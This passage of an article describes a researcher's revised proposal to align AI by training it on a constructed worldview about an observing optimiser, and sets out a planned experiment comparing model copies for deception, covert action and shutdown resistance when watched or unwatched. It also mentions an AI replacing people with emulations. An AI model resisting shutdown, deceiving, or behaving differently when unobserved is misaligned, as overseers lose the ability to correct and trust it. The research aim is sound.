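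The first version doesn't discuss whether artificial people could replace real ones. Its closest argument is that an AI can't take humanity's place because the AI's architecture is incompatible with the human mind that the optimiser is training. An emulated human brain might be compatible, since it would make choices in the same way as the original. That version doesn't explain why an AI couldn't fill the world with emulations and let the biological people die out.

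### A worldview to be tested

Habdank has since revised the proposal substantially. In the first version, he suggested that the optimiser might reward a helpful AI with more computing resources, and he called the resulting alignment "unbreakable". The current version promises the AI only that the simulation will continue, because a promised reward would give it a reason to resist shutdown. It also defines human flourishing as a set of conditions, including free choice and varied lives, and forbids the AI to withhold relief from suffering on the grounds that hardship might be useful training. An AI that followed this rule would help during a plague, unlike one protecting its data.

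Habdank states in the current version that he has not yet trained any model on the worldview, so every claim about its effects is a hypothesis. He doesn't present the optimiser as a fact and thinks developers shouldn't either. He thinks they should tell the AI that the worldview is a construction whose central premise is unsettled, publish the worldview, and let the AI describe it truthfully to anyone who asks.

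Habdank proposes to train copies of the same model on different material and compare how often they deceive people, act covertly or resist shutdown. One copy would learn the full worldview. Others would each learn a single part of it, such as the all-seeing observer or the threat of shutdown, and one would learn an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to good behaviour. The researchers would test each copy both when it believed somebody was watching and when it didn't. In the first version, Habdank planned to look for references to the optimiser in the model's reasoning, but he now counts these only as a sign that the model has learned the vocabulary.

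A good result would show that a belief about people's importance can restrain an AI, whether or not anyone needs people as a source of data. Habdank also plans to train one copy on a plain statement that human flourishing matters, with no simulation or optimiser. He says developers should prefer this simpler method if that copy behaves as well as the one with the full worldview.
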